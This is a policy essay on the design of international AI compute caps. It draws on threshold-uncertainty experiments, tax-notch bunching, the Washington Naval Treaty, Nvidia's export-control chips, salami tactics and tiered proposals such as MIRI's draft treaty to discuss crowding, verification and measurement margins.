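| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Widening the range of possible thresholds from 10 chips to 20 was enough to make cooperation fail. Even the six unsuccessful groups in the 145–155 game had at least a 30% chance of escaping the loss, while every group in the 140–160 game was certain to suffer it.

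A newer experiment found that narrowing the uncertainty about a threshold partway through a game can help players cooperate. In Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, 240 people played a ten-round game in groups of six. Most groups began knowing only that the threshold was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of these groups learned that it was between $108 and $132, which improved cooperation and lowered the chance of catastrophe, though not reliably. Narrowing the range to between $84 and $156 did not help. The paper also cites evidence that people cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with none, so warning of a danger can still be worthwhile when its threshold is uncertain.

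### The danger and the limit are different things

These results only partly support a precise compute limit, because the experiments varied what players knew about where the danger was. If governments agree on 10^25 FLOP, they know where the limit is, but they still don't know how much computation would produce an AI that escapes human control. They could learn that only through research or a disaster.

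Suppose the danger begins somewhere between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP, with the probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, and a treaty sets the limit at 10^25. A run 10% over the limit has about a 2% chance of reaching the danger, and a run at twice the limit has about a 15% chance. A government that badly wanted the larger model might accept the 2% risk, and then justify another 10% increase in the same way. Making the limit precise does not make the physical danger of crossing it any more certain.

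Climate negotiators had this problem with the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, which set a precise target of keeping global warming below 2°C. Barrett and Dannenberg wrote that the cuts countries had pledged virtually guaranteed they would miss it, and within a year negotiators were discussing a target of 1.5°C. Crossing a politically chosen threshold does not automatically cause a catastrophe, and Barrett and Dannenberg think negotiators wanted scientists to set the threshold because only one set by nature would be credible.

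Governments can attach their own penalty to a compute limit. Barrett and Dannenberg give the example of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, which restricts trade with countries that don't join. A known penalty at a known limit would give states a reason to stop there even if nobody knew how much compute was dangerous. The strongest case against a deliberately vague limit is that it adds uncertainty about the penalty to the unavoidable uncertainty about the danger.

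However, the size of the catastrophe also matters. If each player in the experiment had stood to lose €150 instead of €15, the formula would have allowed a range of about 158 chips, wide enough to include the 100–200 game. Governments that believed superintelligence could kill everyone might therefore hold back even with very little idea of where the danger began. But Barrett and Dannenberg didn't test losses of that size, and no player in their game could gain by causing the catastrophe. A government, in contrast, might think that a training run that risked disaster could also make it the most powerful state in the world.

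### How far has the rival got?

Even with a clear limit, each government would worry about how close the other was to AGI. Sarah Kreps, in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), argues that a long period of such doubt is more dangerous than AGI itself. Governments could count missiles by satellite in the Cold War, but much AI progress is hidden in code, data and private computing clusters. States that can't tell what their rivals have tend to assume the worst, and may decide that waiting is riskier than attacking.

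Kreps concludes that faster development could be safer if governments can see enough of each other's progress. Miles Brundage argues in the same collection that speed is itself a danger because competitors cut corners on safety. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expected computers to do almost all valuable computer-based work better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Progress since then has been closer to Brundage's forecast. The uncertain period may be shorter than Kreps feared, but governments will also have less time to agree on what to disclose.

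A compute cap could make Kreps's problem worse by holding both states short of AGI for years while better algorithms slowly reduced the computing they needed. But her argument depends on visibility as well as speed, and she lists the scale of training among the signals that rivals could observe. A cap with regular reports would provide that information without a race. A vague limit would provide less, because neither side would know which runs it had to explain.

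Research on past crises gives another reason to settle the limit early. Beardsley and Wilkenfeld indicate that crises are most volatile in their early stages, which is worrying for MAIM because rivals are also likely to know least about each other's limits then. Altman finds that land grabs are more common in grey areas but wars are less common, which gives some hope that an early test would stay small. There is less hope if either government thinks it could lose everything through a few weeks' delay.

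Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that, if talks fail, a state could use a limited act of sabotage to warn a rival that it has gone too far. But the most discreet sabotage looks like an ordinary technical fault. Engineers might spend weeks replacing equipment without realising that anyone had objected to their work. If they did discover an attack, their government would still have to guess which project had provoked it and what to stop.

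## Do the parties crowd up against the line?

A government that knows exactly where a limit lies knows how far it can go without a penalty. If every state and company trains right up to 10^25 FLOP, they all comply, but a small mistake or a disputed count could put any of them over. Economists call this crowding on the permitted side of a threshold *bunching*. They have studied it mostly with tax records, which show how millions of people behave near the same threshold.

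### Notches and kinks

At a *notch*, the total cost jumps. Suppose a government takes 10% of all income from people who earn up to $50,000, and 12% of all income from people who earn more. Someone who earns $50,000 pays $5,000, and someone who earns a dollar more pays about $6,000. Nobody should want to earn $50,500, because they would take home less than at $50,000. At a *kink*, only the rate on additional income changes. If the 12% applies just to income above $50,000, the extra dollar adds only 12 cents of tax, so people have much less reason to avoid earning it.

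Pakistan's income tax used to have many notches, which are incomes at which the total tax bill jumps. Kleven and Waseem (2013), in *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities*, studied all of the roughly 4 million personal income tax returns filed there from 2006 to 2009. For self-employed people, the tax rate rose from 0 to 25% over thirteen notches. At an income of 500,000 rupees, then roughly $6,000 to $8,000, earning one more rupee added 12,500 rupees of tax. A person had to earn about 14,000 rupees more to restore the same take-home pay.

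To measure the bunching, the economists estimated what incomes would have looked like without the notches. They counted taxpayers in narrow income bands, left out the bands near a threshold and fitted a smooth curve through the rest. They treated any excess over the curve just below the threshold as bunching. But people with poor records tend to report round numbers, and the thresholds were round numbers too. The economists therefore looked separately at the 40% or so of self-employed people who did not report an even number of thousands. For the full sample, they compared the notches with similar round numbers where the tax rate stayed the same.

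Waseem reports in *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment* that among self-employed people who did not round, bunching at four of the higher notches was 1.7 to 5.5 times the height of the curve. For every 100 people a narrow band there would normally have held, another 170 to 550 had gathered just below the line. Bunching among wage earners, who faced smaller notches and had less freedom to adjust their incomes, was only 0.3 to 0.8 times the height.

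Even so, most people just above a notch did not respond, although a lower income would have left them with more money. This was true of 51% to 86% of the self-employed and as many as 90% of wage earners. Some had misunderstood the tax. Bunching grew over the four years, which suggests that people were learning. AI developers are few, employ lawyers and can calculate their compute in advance, so they would probably respond to a notch faster than Pakistani taxpayers did.

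*Behavioral Responses to Notches* (Kleven and Waseem, 2012), an earlier version of the study, describes a 2008 reform that replaced notches with kinks for wage earners. Bunching disappeared at the old thresholds, except for a little at 500,000 rupees, where people below the line still did not have to file a return. The new kinks produced no statistically significant bunching. But the new system was so complicated that about 20% of the people who should have used the new schedule calculated their tax under the old one, and some of them may not have noticed the kinks.

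Kinks can also produce crowding when the reported number is easy to manipulate. Most Pakistani companies paid either 35% of their profits or 0.5% of their sales, whichever was more. The two taxes are equal when profits are 1.43% of sales. Above that margin, a company could cut its tax by claiming extra costs, but below it, extra costs saved nothing. Companies bunched sharply around that margin. They had almost no reason to change what they produced because of the kink, so Waseem concludes that most of the bunching was evasion. Inspectors who found many declared training runs just under a compute cap would similarly have to work out whether developers had used less compute or only counted less of it.

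### The same choice with compute

Suppose each doubling of compute above a line at 10^25 FLOP is worth 4 to a developer, up to the run size it would choose without a rule. Under a sharp rule, crossing the line brings a fixed penalty of 30. A developer that wants seven doublings would gain 28 before the penalty, so it stops at the line, while one that wants eight would gain 32, so it crosses and accepts the penalty. The rule stops every developer whose preferred run is no more than seven doublings above the line, or 128 times the limit.

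Under a graduated rule, the first five doublings cost 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8, and each later one costs at least 8. The first three are worth more than they cost but the fourth is not, so a developer stops three doublings above the line, at 8 × 10^25 FLOP, unless it wanted a smaller run anyway.

| Preferred run, in doublings above the line | Under the fixed penalty of 30 | Under the graduated charges |
|---|---|---|
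| 1 | Stops at the line | Goes 1 doubling over |
| 3 | Stops at the line | Goes 3 over |
| 7 | Stops at the line | Goes 3 over |
| 8 | Goes 8 over | Goes 3 over |
| 10 | Goes 10 over | Goes 3 over |

The graduated rule removes the pile-up at 10^25, but developers exceed the line by up to a factor of eight. If they all valued a doubling at 4, many would crowd together three doublings above the line. In practice their values would differ, so the runs would spread out. A developer that valued each doubling at 2.5 would stop after two, and one that valued it at 6 would stop after four. Each charge is still a small notch, though. A developer that wanted to exceed the line by less than 19%, or a quarter of a doubling, would rather stay at the line than incur the first charge of 1.

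The bottom rows of the table show a weakness of the fixed penalty. Once a developer accepts the penalty of 30, using more compute does not increase the penalty, so it expands the run to its preferred size. The graduated charges stop the most ambitious developers much earlier. Which rule is safer depends on where the danger begins. If a run at four times the limit could be catastrophic, the overshoot is unacceptable, and negotiators would need a much higher first charge or a lower line. If the danger starts at a hundred times the limit, the fixed penalty is riskier because it fails to stop the largest runs.

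### Cruisers of 10,000 tons

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a well-known case of crowding in arms control. It limited the total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers for the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. Cruisers were smaller, faster warships that scouted and protected trade. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but it didn't limit how many a navy could build.

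Most cruisers at the time were much smaller. Britain's wartime C class displaced about 4,000 tons and the American Omaha class about 7,000, both with 6-inch guns. Within a few years all five navies were building cruisers of around 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns, because no admiral wanted an 8,000-ton ship that might have to fight a 10,000-ton one.

The treaty may not be the only cause of this. Britain already had the new Hawkins class, just under 10,000 tons, and wanted to keep it. American planners were interested in large cruisers that could cross the Pacific. Cruisers would probably have grown without the treaty, and its limit also kept them from growing further. After the treaties lapsed, the United States built the Baltimore class, at about 14,000 tons.

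The negotiators had defined a ship's tonnage to include its crew, ammunition and stores but not its fuel, so that a navy with long distances to cover would not have to sacrifice guns or armour. But designers couldn't be sure of a ship's final weight until it was nearly complete. The Americans were so cautious that the Pensacola came out at about 9,100 tons, 900 tons under the limit, which they could have used for protection. Japan's Myōkō class came out at nearly 11,000 tons, and Italy knowingly built its Zara class even heavier.

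A breach did not always cause trouble. After an explosion damaged the Zara-class cruiser Gorizia in 1936, it went to Gibraltar for repairs, where British dockyard workers could tell that it was well over the weight limit. No confrontation followed. A cruiser 10 or 20% too heavy could not decide a war, and Britain had bigger worries about Italy that year. A state that believed a rival's extra compute might produce a superintelligence would find it harder to stay calm.

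Because every navy was building the largest cruisers allowed, governments began to argue about how many each could have, and talks in Geneva collapsed over this in 1927. In 1930 the London Naval Treaty capped cruisers with 8-inch guns at 18 for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan. American and Japanese designers then built large ships with fifteen guns of about 6 inches, which put them in a different category. Japan declared its Mogami class at 8,500 tons, though the ships were heavier, and later gave them 8-inch guns.

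The London treaty also left ships of up to 600 tons unrestricted. Japan fitted small torpedo boats with so many weapons that they became top-heavy. In 1934 one of them, the Tomozuru, capsized in a storm and most of its crew died.

### Chips built to the export rules

Nvidia's chips for China are a more recent case. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and had a processing score of at least 4,800. The score is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it operates on. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 4,992. It exchanges data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so it met both conditions.

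Within about a month, Nvidia was offering the A800, an A100 with slower links. The H800 was a similar version of the H100.

| Chip | Link speed, gigabytes per second | Processing score |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 |
| A800, for China | 400 | 4,992 |
| H100 | 900 | 15,824 |
| H800, for China | 400 | 15,824 |
| H20, for China | 900 | 2,368 |

The H800 was as fast as the H100 at the arithmetic that matters most in training. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported using 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model in 2024, and its engineers wrote software to get around the chip's slower links. The rule had achieved little even though Nvidia obeyed it.

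In October 2023 officials dropped the test of link speed and restricted any chip with a score of 4,800 or more. They also added a lower tier, which began at a score of 2,400 for most chips that packed a lot of performance into a small area. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368, 1.3% below that threshold. Although the new rule was graduated, it still produced crowding at the edge of its lower tier.

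The second rule limited processing speed much more than the first, since the H20 had only about 15% of the H100's. But the score left out memory. The H20 had more memory than the original H100 and could read from it faster, which made it good at inference. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence, and a few months later it said it would grant licences.

In December 2023, when Nvidia was preparing the H20, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular cut-off so that China could use it for AI, she would put export controls on it the next day. A threat like this might discourage crowding, but it also makes a published limit less reliable. Companies have less reason to stay below the line if the government may punish them anyway.

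More recently, the problem has moved from chip design to chip access. In November 2026, the US export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), announced a rule to stop companies from evading the restrictions by renting chips abroad. BIS (2026) presents the rule as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies based in China. They also need one for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

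These routes could matter more than the design of any one chip. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates that strict enforcement against smuggling and remote access, combined with ending licences for Nvidia's H200, would double America's lead in computing power over Chinese firms in 2027, from six times to twelve. The comparison with a treaty is imperfect because China never agreed to these limits and Nvidia was trying to sell as much as the law allowed. A state that had signed a compute cap might want it to work, but its companies would have motives much like Nvidia's.

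### Do AI developers stay just under legal thresholds?

There is no public evidence that any developer has sized a training run to stay under a legal threshold. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) warns that developers could avoid duties under the EU's AI Act by using techniques that improve a model without much extra training compute. But it also found that around 20 models already appeared to exceed the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

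Crowding would be hard to detect. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) notes that developers of most well-known commercial models don't disclose their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. If those estimates could be wrong by a factor of two, outsiders would struggle to tell a run just below 10^25 FLOP from one well above it. There are also too few models for the method that worked in Pakistan. Twenty models spread evenly between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP would average only three per doubling, so a cluster of five could easily be chance.

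Meta was plainly willing to cross the line. Three months after releasing Llama 3 70B, which used an estimated 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP and might look deliberately kept under the line, it released a larger model trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

A lack of crowding would be unsurprising, because exceeding these thresholds mostly brings paperwork. In the earlier example, a penalty of 1 instead of 30 would stop only developers that wanted to exceed the line by less than 19%. A ban would create a far larger notch. Companies' behaviour under today's laws is therefore weak evidence of what they would do under an international cap.

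### When crowding leaves no margin

Crowding just below a limit can mean that the limit works. If ten developers would each have trained at 5 × 10^25 FLOP and all stop at 9.9 × 10^24, the agreement has cut their training compute by about 80%. The crowding is harmless if inspectors can count accurately, the danger begins well above the limit, and the count includes everything important.

Inaccurate counting can make runs just under the limit look like violations. Suppose outside estimates have a typical error of 10%, and errors in either direction are equally likely. A run at 99% of the limit will appear to break it about 46% of the time, compared with less than 1% for a run at 80%. Ten honest developers at 99% would produce four or five false alarms. This is the main reason for a margin that absorbs measurement error.

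A training run can also cross its limit much faster than a warship could. A navy could not add 4,000 tons to a 9,990-ton cruiser overnight, but a cluster of 100,000 H100s running at half their peak speed would go from 99% of a 10^25 FLOP limit to 100% in about 34 minutes. Rivals who see each other that close to the limit have almost no time to find out whether the other intends to stop.

### Crossing in slices

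A state that has reached the line may try to move it. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling illustrates salami tactics with a child who has been told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with bare feet in the water, then stands up, then wades a little. No single step seems worth punishing, and soon the parents are calling to the child not to swim out of sight.

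Schelling thought that nearly every commitment has some level below which nobody will enforce it. No country starts a war because a few drunken soldiers wander over its border. A rival can probe that level, claiming the intrusion was an accident if it meets resistance and setting a precedent if it doesn't. Probing works best when there is "no sharp qualitative division" between a small violation and a large one, and a limit in FLOP has no such division. If the other side tolerates each run that is 10% larger than the last one it accepted, runs that start at the limit will be more than twice as large after eight steps and more than ten times as large after 25.

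*Salami Tactics* treats each slice as a limited fait accompli, so the victim must decide whether to start a confrontation over something that has already happened. The article cites Altman's finding that since the First World War, states have been about nine times as likely to gain territory by fait accompli as by making threats. Its examples include the American annexation of Florida in the early nineteenth century and Russia's interventions in Georgia and Ukraine.

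The article uses a game-theory model to find five conditions that make salami tactics attractive: retaliation would hurt the victim, the change is hard to reverse, making it takes few resources, the victim has little fear of further losses, and the aggressor expects further gains. A slightly oversized training run could meet all five. Sabotage might start a wider conflict, and the finished model can be copied to a hundred places within hours. The extra 10% of compute costs little, the government can blame a private company or an accounting error, and the next run can be larger. But a single slice gains very little, and salami campaigns have been rare in peacetime disputes over land.

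The model also suggests that a rival should accept a fait accompli only if it would lose more by retaliating than it expects to save, now and in the future. Suppose a rival loses 2 from one oversized run and expects to lose another 3 if it lets the run pass. Sabotage is not worthwhile if the rival would lose 20 by it, and a state that knows this can keep exceeding the limit in small steps. Suspending chip sales, at a loss of 4, is worthwhile only if it would both reverse the gain and prevent the later losses, which together come to 5. The rival also needs to measure every run against the original limit, not the last run it tolerated, or its expected future losses will always look small.

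Schelling mentions another remedy, a reputation for sometimes reacting unreasonably to small violations. This might make a rival more careful about slicing, but a government that exceeded the limit by accident could not count on a mild response.

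## How do tiered limits work, and what do they change?

One way to deal with crowding and slicing is to give developers duties at compute levels well below the ban, so that two governments are already discussing a training run before it nears the limit. Three of the published plans for an international cap do this. Each sets a lower threshold that triggers oversight and an upper threshold that nobody may cross, though the plans differ by a factor of up to a thousand on where to set them.

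### The published figures

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements. Only four name compute thresholds: MIRI's draft treaty; *A Narrow Path*, a plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025), an essay against building AGI or superintelligence; and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, which proposed the "Compute Pause Button". The figures below for *A Narrow Path* come from *How to Catch a GPU*.

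| Proposal | Oversight begins at | Ban begins at | Limits on speed, in FLOP per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10^22: report, approval and monitoring | 10^24, or 10^23 for post-training | Clusters above 1.58 × 10^16 (sixteen H100s) only in monitored sites |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25: licence | 10^27 | Licence from 10^17, ban above 10^19 |
| Aguirre | 10^25: registration and reports | 10^27 | Reports from 10^18, ban above 10^20 |
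| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | No separate line | 10^25, but see below | 10^20 mentioned as an example |

Only the last row might describe a single threshold, and even that is doubtful. Koopmanschap, who co-wrote both papers, lists 10^25 there as a strict ban. But the earlier paper mentions 10^25 only as an example of a figure regulators might use, and describes the result of crossing it as "higher scrutiny".

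The totals also don't all measure the same thing. Aguirre's total includes data preparation, fine-tuning and the training of any teacher model. Under this method, the model in the earlier example, with 6 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training, would total at least 2.25 × 10^25 FLOP, which puts it over the reporting line.

Limits on computing speed serve a different purpose from limits on total compute. Aguirre's ban at 10^20 FLOP per second, roughly the top speed of 100,000 H100s, applies to AI systems in use and would restrict how fast they can work. A speed limit on training clusters could also give governments time to talk. At 10^19 FLOP per second, a training run would take about twelve days to use the last 1% of a 10^27 FLOP cap, while a site with a million H100s at half their top speed would take less than six hours.

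### One run through MIRI's tiers

Suppose a Chinese company plans to train a new model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP, half the amount at which MIRI's ban begins. On 1,000 H100s at half their top speed, the training would take about twelve days.

The first duties apply before anyone plans a run. A cluster this large must be in a site that China has declared to the treaty's technical body, and China must update its register of such clusters at least every 90 days.

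China then declares the run before it starts. The declaration includes all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. The body's staff can read the code and data at the site, under supervision, while a log records what they look at. If they don't get enough access, they can refuse the run. They also agree in advance which small changes the engineers may make during the run.

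Next, inspectors from the United States and China must approve the run in writing at the site. They check that the code uses only methods on an approved list. Inspectors from either country can refuse or ask for changes.

During training, the technical body can ask for checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished model. Inspectors can compare the site's power use and network traffic with the declared plan, or rerun part of the work to check the result. If the company kept training after the planned finish, it would take almost twelve more days to reach the ban, which would give inspectors time to notice the overrun and ask about it.

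If the checkpoints show worrying abilities, the technical body can order a pause. This power is limited because the United States and China can each veto the body's decisions, and Scher and colleagues make no exception for pauses. Either government can stop the run before it starts, but once it is under way, China could veto an order to pause its own company's run.

The kind of training matters as well as the amount. If the company spent the same 5 × 10^23 FLOP on further training of DeepSeek-R1, the run would be illegal, because the draft treats all training of models that existed before the agreement as post-training, which it bans above 10^23 FLOP.

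### The same run with only a ban

Under a treaty with a single threshold at 10^24, the company would not have to tell anyone about its run. American analysts might not know the site exists. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellite pictures can reliably reveal data centres with about 10,000 H100s or more, because few buildings of that size need such large cooling plants. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same sort of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or a supermarket.

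If an employee tells the Americans about the cluster, they can work out that it could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 23 days, but they won't know that the company plans to stop after twelve. The governments' first contact about this run would probably be the Americans asking whether China was breaking the treaty.

This comparison slightly understates what a single threshold can do, because a treaty with only one could still require states to declare their data centres and admit inspectors, who would know how long the chips had been running. Much of the calming effect comes from inspection, which doesn't need tiers. The lower tier adds a statement of what the developer intends to do and a chance to object before the developer starts.

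### What governments gain

The statement has to come before the training run starts, because the largest clusters could pass both of MIRI's compute thresholds within a few hours. A report filed when the run crosses the lower threshold would be nearly useless.

The gap between the thresholds is more helpful over several years. All three tiered plans set their ban at 100 times the lower threshold. If training compute kept growing fourfold a year, developers would take about 3.3 years to get from the lower threshold to the ban. Officials could also test the models trained in between. If each year's models were more capable for the same compute, officials would learn that algorithms were improving despite the draft's restrictions on research.

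A lower tier would also give officials practice at handling complaints. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will have exceeded 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft puts the number in 2025 at about 30. That implies roughly 20 to 80 new models a year above the lower threshold used by Aguirre and by Miotti and colleagues. A treaty would change those numbers, and MIRI's threshold of 10^22 would cover far more runs. But even 20 a year would give the two sides regular cases to handle. MIRI's draft requires a government to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. Officials who had already followed this procedure over a missing data log would be better prepared for a complaint about a banned run.

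The third gain is a record of compliance, though its value is easy to overrate. In the earlier game between two states, restraint made sense for a state only if it thought its rival was more than two-thirds likely to show restraint too. Suppose Washington starts at 60%, and thinks that 90% of sincere governments and 70% of those that intend to cheat later would get through a year of declarations without a violation. One clean year raises its estimate to 66%, still just below two-thirds, and a second raises it to 71%. But a patient cheat would declare every small run perfectly. If Washington expects cheats to have clean records as often as sincere governments do, its estimate stays at 60%.

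### More lines to argue about

Each extra tier adds a threshold that lawyers can dispute, and MIRI's draft already contains an example. Suppose 1.5 × 10^23 of the Chinese company's 5 × 10^23 FLOP goes into reinforcement learning after pre-training. The treaty's text bans any post-training above 10^23 FLOP, so the run is illegal. But according to the commentary, this ban is meant for models created before the agreement, so the run may be legal. A treaty with one threshold for all training would not have this problem.

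Tiers based on ability are even vaguer. Aguirre proposes sorting AI systems by whether they are strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. Developers of a system strong in two of these would have to register its training, and a system strong in all three would need a safety plan approved in advance. If an AI agent asks its user for permission twice a day, governments could argue for months about whether it is strongly autonomous.

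Aguirre replies that prohibitions should be "as crisp as possible", but the rules for managing permitted systems can have grey areas if capable institutions apply them. This is sensible, because a mistake about registration does much less harm than a mistake about a ban.

Whether tiers are worth the extra disputes depends on how often those disputes escalate. Suppose a single ban produces one dispute every five years, with a 10% chance that it becomes a serious confrontation, so the risk is 2% a year. If tiers halve the number of disputes about the ban but add three smaller disputes a year, they reduce the overall risk only if each small dispute has less than about a 0.33% chance of becoming serious. That seems achievable for a dispute over a late form, but less so for one over an undeclared cluster found in a military building.

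A low threshold is also hard to enforce, because a developer can exceed it in about two weeks with the sixteen H100s that MIRI's draft allows outside monitored sites. Some developers will exceed it without reporting it, and a government that discovers such a run will have to decide whether the violation was careless or deliberate.

### Secrets

A company that hands over its code and data before every run risks exposing them to competitors. To guard against this, MIRI's draft would keep the review on site and forbid inspectors from taking away data or storage devices. Governments would not get access to models they did not train unless the owner agreed. Because methods would have to come from the approved list, the code should also contain few new ideas worth stealing, though the training data could still be valuable.

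Another part of the draft undermines these protections by requiring the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives or generates, unfiltered, so that each can check the other's compliance. On a plain reading, that includes the checkpoints. Neither government could accept the text with this contradiction in it.

The problem comes from how much information MIRI asks for, and a tiered limit can require less. Aguirre would start with quarterly estimates of the total compute and later add cryptographic proof from the chips. Inspectors would not need to see the data or the model. This would protect secrets better, but officials would learn less about what the developer was trying to build.

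### A permit to go up to the line

Once developers have filed the paperwork, they may treat everything below the ban as permitted, as they can under today's domestic laws. They would then cluster just below the upper limit with official approval.

MIRI's answer is to let inspectors refuse approval, which would discourage a company from planning a run at 99% of the limit. But the draft doesn't list the grounds for refusal or set a deadline for a decision. American inspectors could refuse every Chinese run above 10^22 FLOP, and Chinese inspectors could do the same to American runs. Each government would have a veto over much of the other's ordinary AI research, which seems unlikely to calm either of them. A better rule would approve a run automatically after, say, ten days unless an inspector gave a reason from an agreed list. One reason on the list could be that the run is planned too close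 to the ban.

The hardest objection to answer is that the highest limit stays as sharp as before. Under MIRI's draft, a run of 1.01 × 10^24 FLOP is still illegal, while one of 0.99 × 10^24 may still be legal. But tiers do change what governments know when a run reaches that limit. If the run was declared, inspectors have the plan, the logs and perhaps several checkpoints, so they can tell repeated work from a deliberate overrun far better than an analyst who has only an electricity bill.

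Aguirre mentions *A Narrow Path* as an alternative that relies on clear prohibitions rather than graduated restrictions, with a single international body developing all frontier AI. Aguirre would endorse that plan too but thinks it needs even more political will. But according to Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, the plan also has a licensing threshold at 10^25, below its ban at 10^27. People who want firm prohibitions also seem to want some warning before anyone reaches them.

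### Waiting for a warning sign

Tiers can also depend on events. Under a *conditional treaty*, governments agree now on strict duties that begin only if agreed warning signs appear. One sign might be an AI system that can complete a month of AI research without help. Until then, the Chinese company might only have to notify the other government of its run. After the sign appeared, the company would need approval or might face a ban.

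Tiered limits are attractive because governments can sign without agreeing about the danger. Suppose strict duties apply only if a warning sign appears, and would then impose a burden of 10 units on each state. A government that sees a 10% chance of the warning sign expects a burden of 1. One that sees an 80% chance expects a burden of 8, but it also expects to need the protection. Both might accept, although the first would have rejected a treaty that imposed the full burden from the start.

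Scher and colleagues reject the related idea of waiting for a warning sign before pausing, because the sign might come too late. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments have to control how people use it as well as what they train next, which requires much more intrusive inspections. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* likewise rejects tests for dangerous abilities as the main trigger for a pause, because such tests can't detect dangers that nobody thought to test for. It proposes using broader tests to help adjust a compute threshold.

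The warning sign would also create a sharp line, and at a bad moment. The state whose model first showed the ability would have the most to lose from stopping and would control most of the evidence. Its rival would want to declare as early as possible that the sign had appeared. To limit this problem, the treaty could let either government trigger the strict duties for a short period while a joint team examined the evidence.

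Verification also has to start before the sign appears. MIRI's draft gives governments 120 days to find their large clusters and move them into declared sites. If that work began only when the sign appeared, one site with 100,000 H100s at half speed could perform about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in those 120 days, which is 500 times the threshold for MIRI's ban. A conditional treaty should therefore put the chip registers and inspectors in place at the start and delay only the restrictions until the sign appears.

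MIRI suggests somewhat similar steps toward the treaty it proposes. The United States and China would first track their chips and set up secure channels, then notify each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate limits. But each stage depends on political will, and no warning sign would automatically trigger the next stage.

### Where the first dispute happens

Tiers can make the first dispute less serious, although they still leave a sharp cutoff. Under a single ban, governments may first argue when one suspects another of breaking the treaty's most important rule, whereas tiers let them argue first about an incomplete declaration for a training run at half the limit. A dispute of that kind doesn't require anyone to decide immediately whether to sabotage a data centre.

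Tiered limits work only if a small violation has small consequences, and MIRI's draft does not clearly ensure that. The draft assumes that anyone who violates the limits in its article on training is aiming at superintelligence, and that article contains both the bans and the reporting rule. Suppose a university lab runs sixteen H100s at half speed for three weeks, performs 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP and forgets to report it. On a strict reading, the lab faces the same charge as a secret project ten thousand times larger, and the draft allows sabotage as a last resort in response to that charge. Crossing the lower threshold could then have consequences as severe as crossing the upper one, and far more people could cross it by accident. Negotiators should apply the assumption only to runs above the ban threshold and treat a missed report as a reporting violation.

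Tiers help least against a government that hides a run from the beginning. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a state works hard to conceal them, and 10,000 H100s at half speed would reach MIRI's ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP in a little over two days. The lower threshold makes a violation easier to prove, because the accuser needs to show only that the run was undeclared and above 10^22 FLOP, not that it passed 10^24. But the rival would learn of the run and the deception at the same time, without earlier, smaller disputes to prepare it.

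## How wide should a buffer zone be?

An agreement's buffer zone needs a margin on each side of the legal limit. Inspectors have to measure even the training runs that developers declare in advance, and their measurements will be slightly off. A *measurement margin* between the size of routine runs and the limit keeps these errors from leading to false accusations against honest developers. A *safety margin* between the limit and the amount of compute at which AI becomes dangerous gives governments time to act if somebody breaks the limit.

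### Room for error

Suppose that inspectors' estimates follow a normal distribution with a typical error of 20%. About two-thirds of their estimates will be within 20% of the true figure, and about 95% will be within 40%. A run at 70% of the limit will appear to break it only if the estimate is at least 43% too high (1 / 0.7 ≈ 1.43). That is 2.14 times the typical error, and the chance of it is 1.6%. A run at 95% of the limit will appear to break it if the estimate is at least about 5% too high, and the chance of that is 40%.

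| Actual size of the run, as a share of the limit | Chance that it appears to break the limit (20% error) | Chance with a 6% error |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 48% | 43% |
| 95% | 40% | 19% |
| 90% | 29% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% | Almost none |
| 70% | 1.6% | Almost none |
| 50% | Almost none | Almost none |

These are the chances that an innocent run causes an alarm. The share of alarms that are false also depends on how many developers are cheating.

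Negotiators could decide what risk of a false alarm they will accept and calculate the margin from that. The chance of an overestimate larger than 2.33 times the typical error is 1%, so to keep the risk at 1%, a run can be no larger than 1/(1 + 2.33 × the typical error) of the limit. That is 68% of the limit with a 20% error and 88% with a 6% error. If outsiders' estimates were typically wrong by a factor of two, as they might be for a secretive developer, a run could be only about a fifth of the limit.

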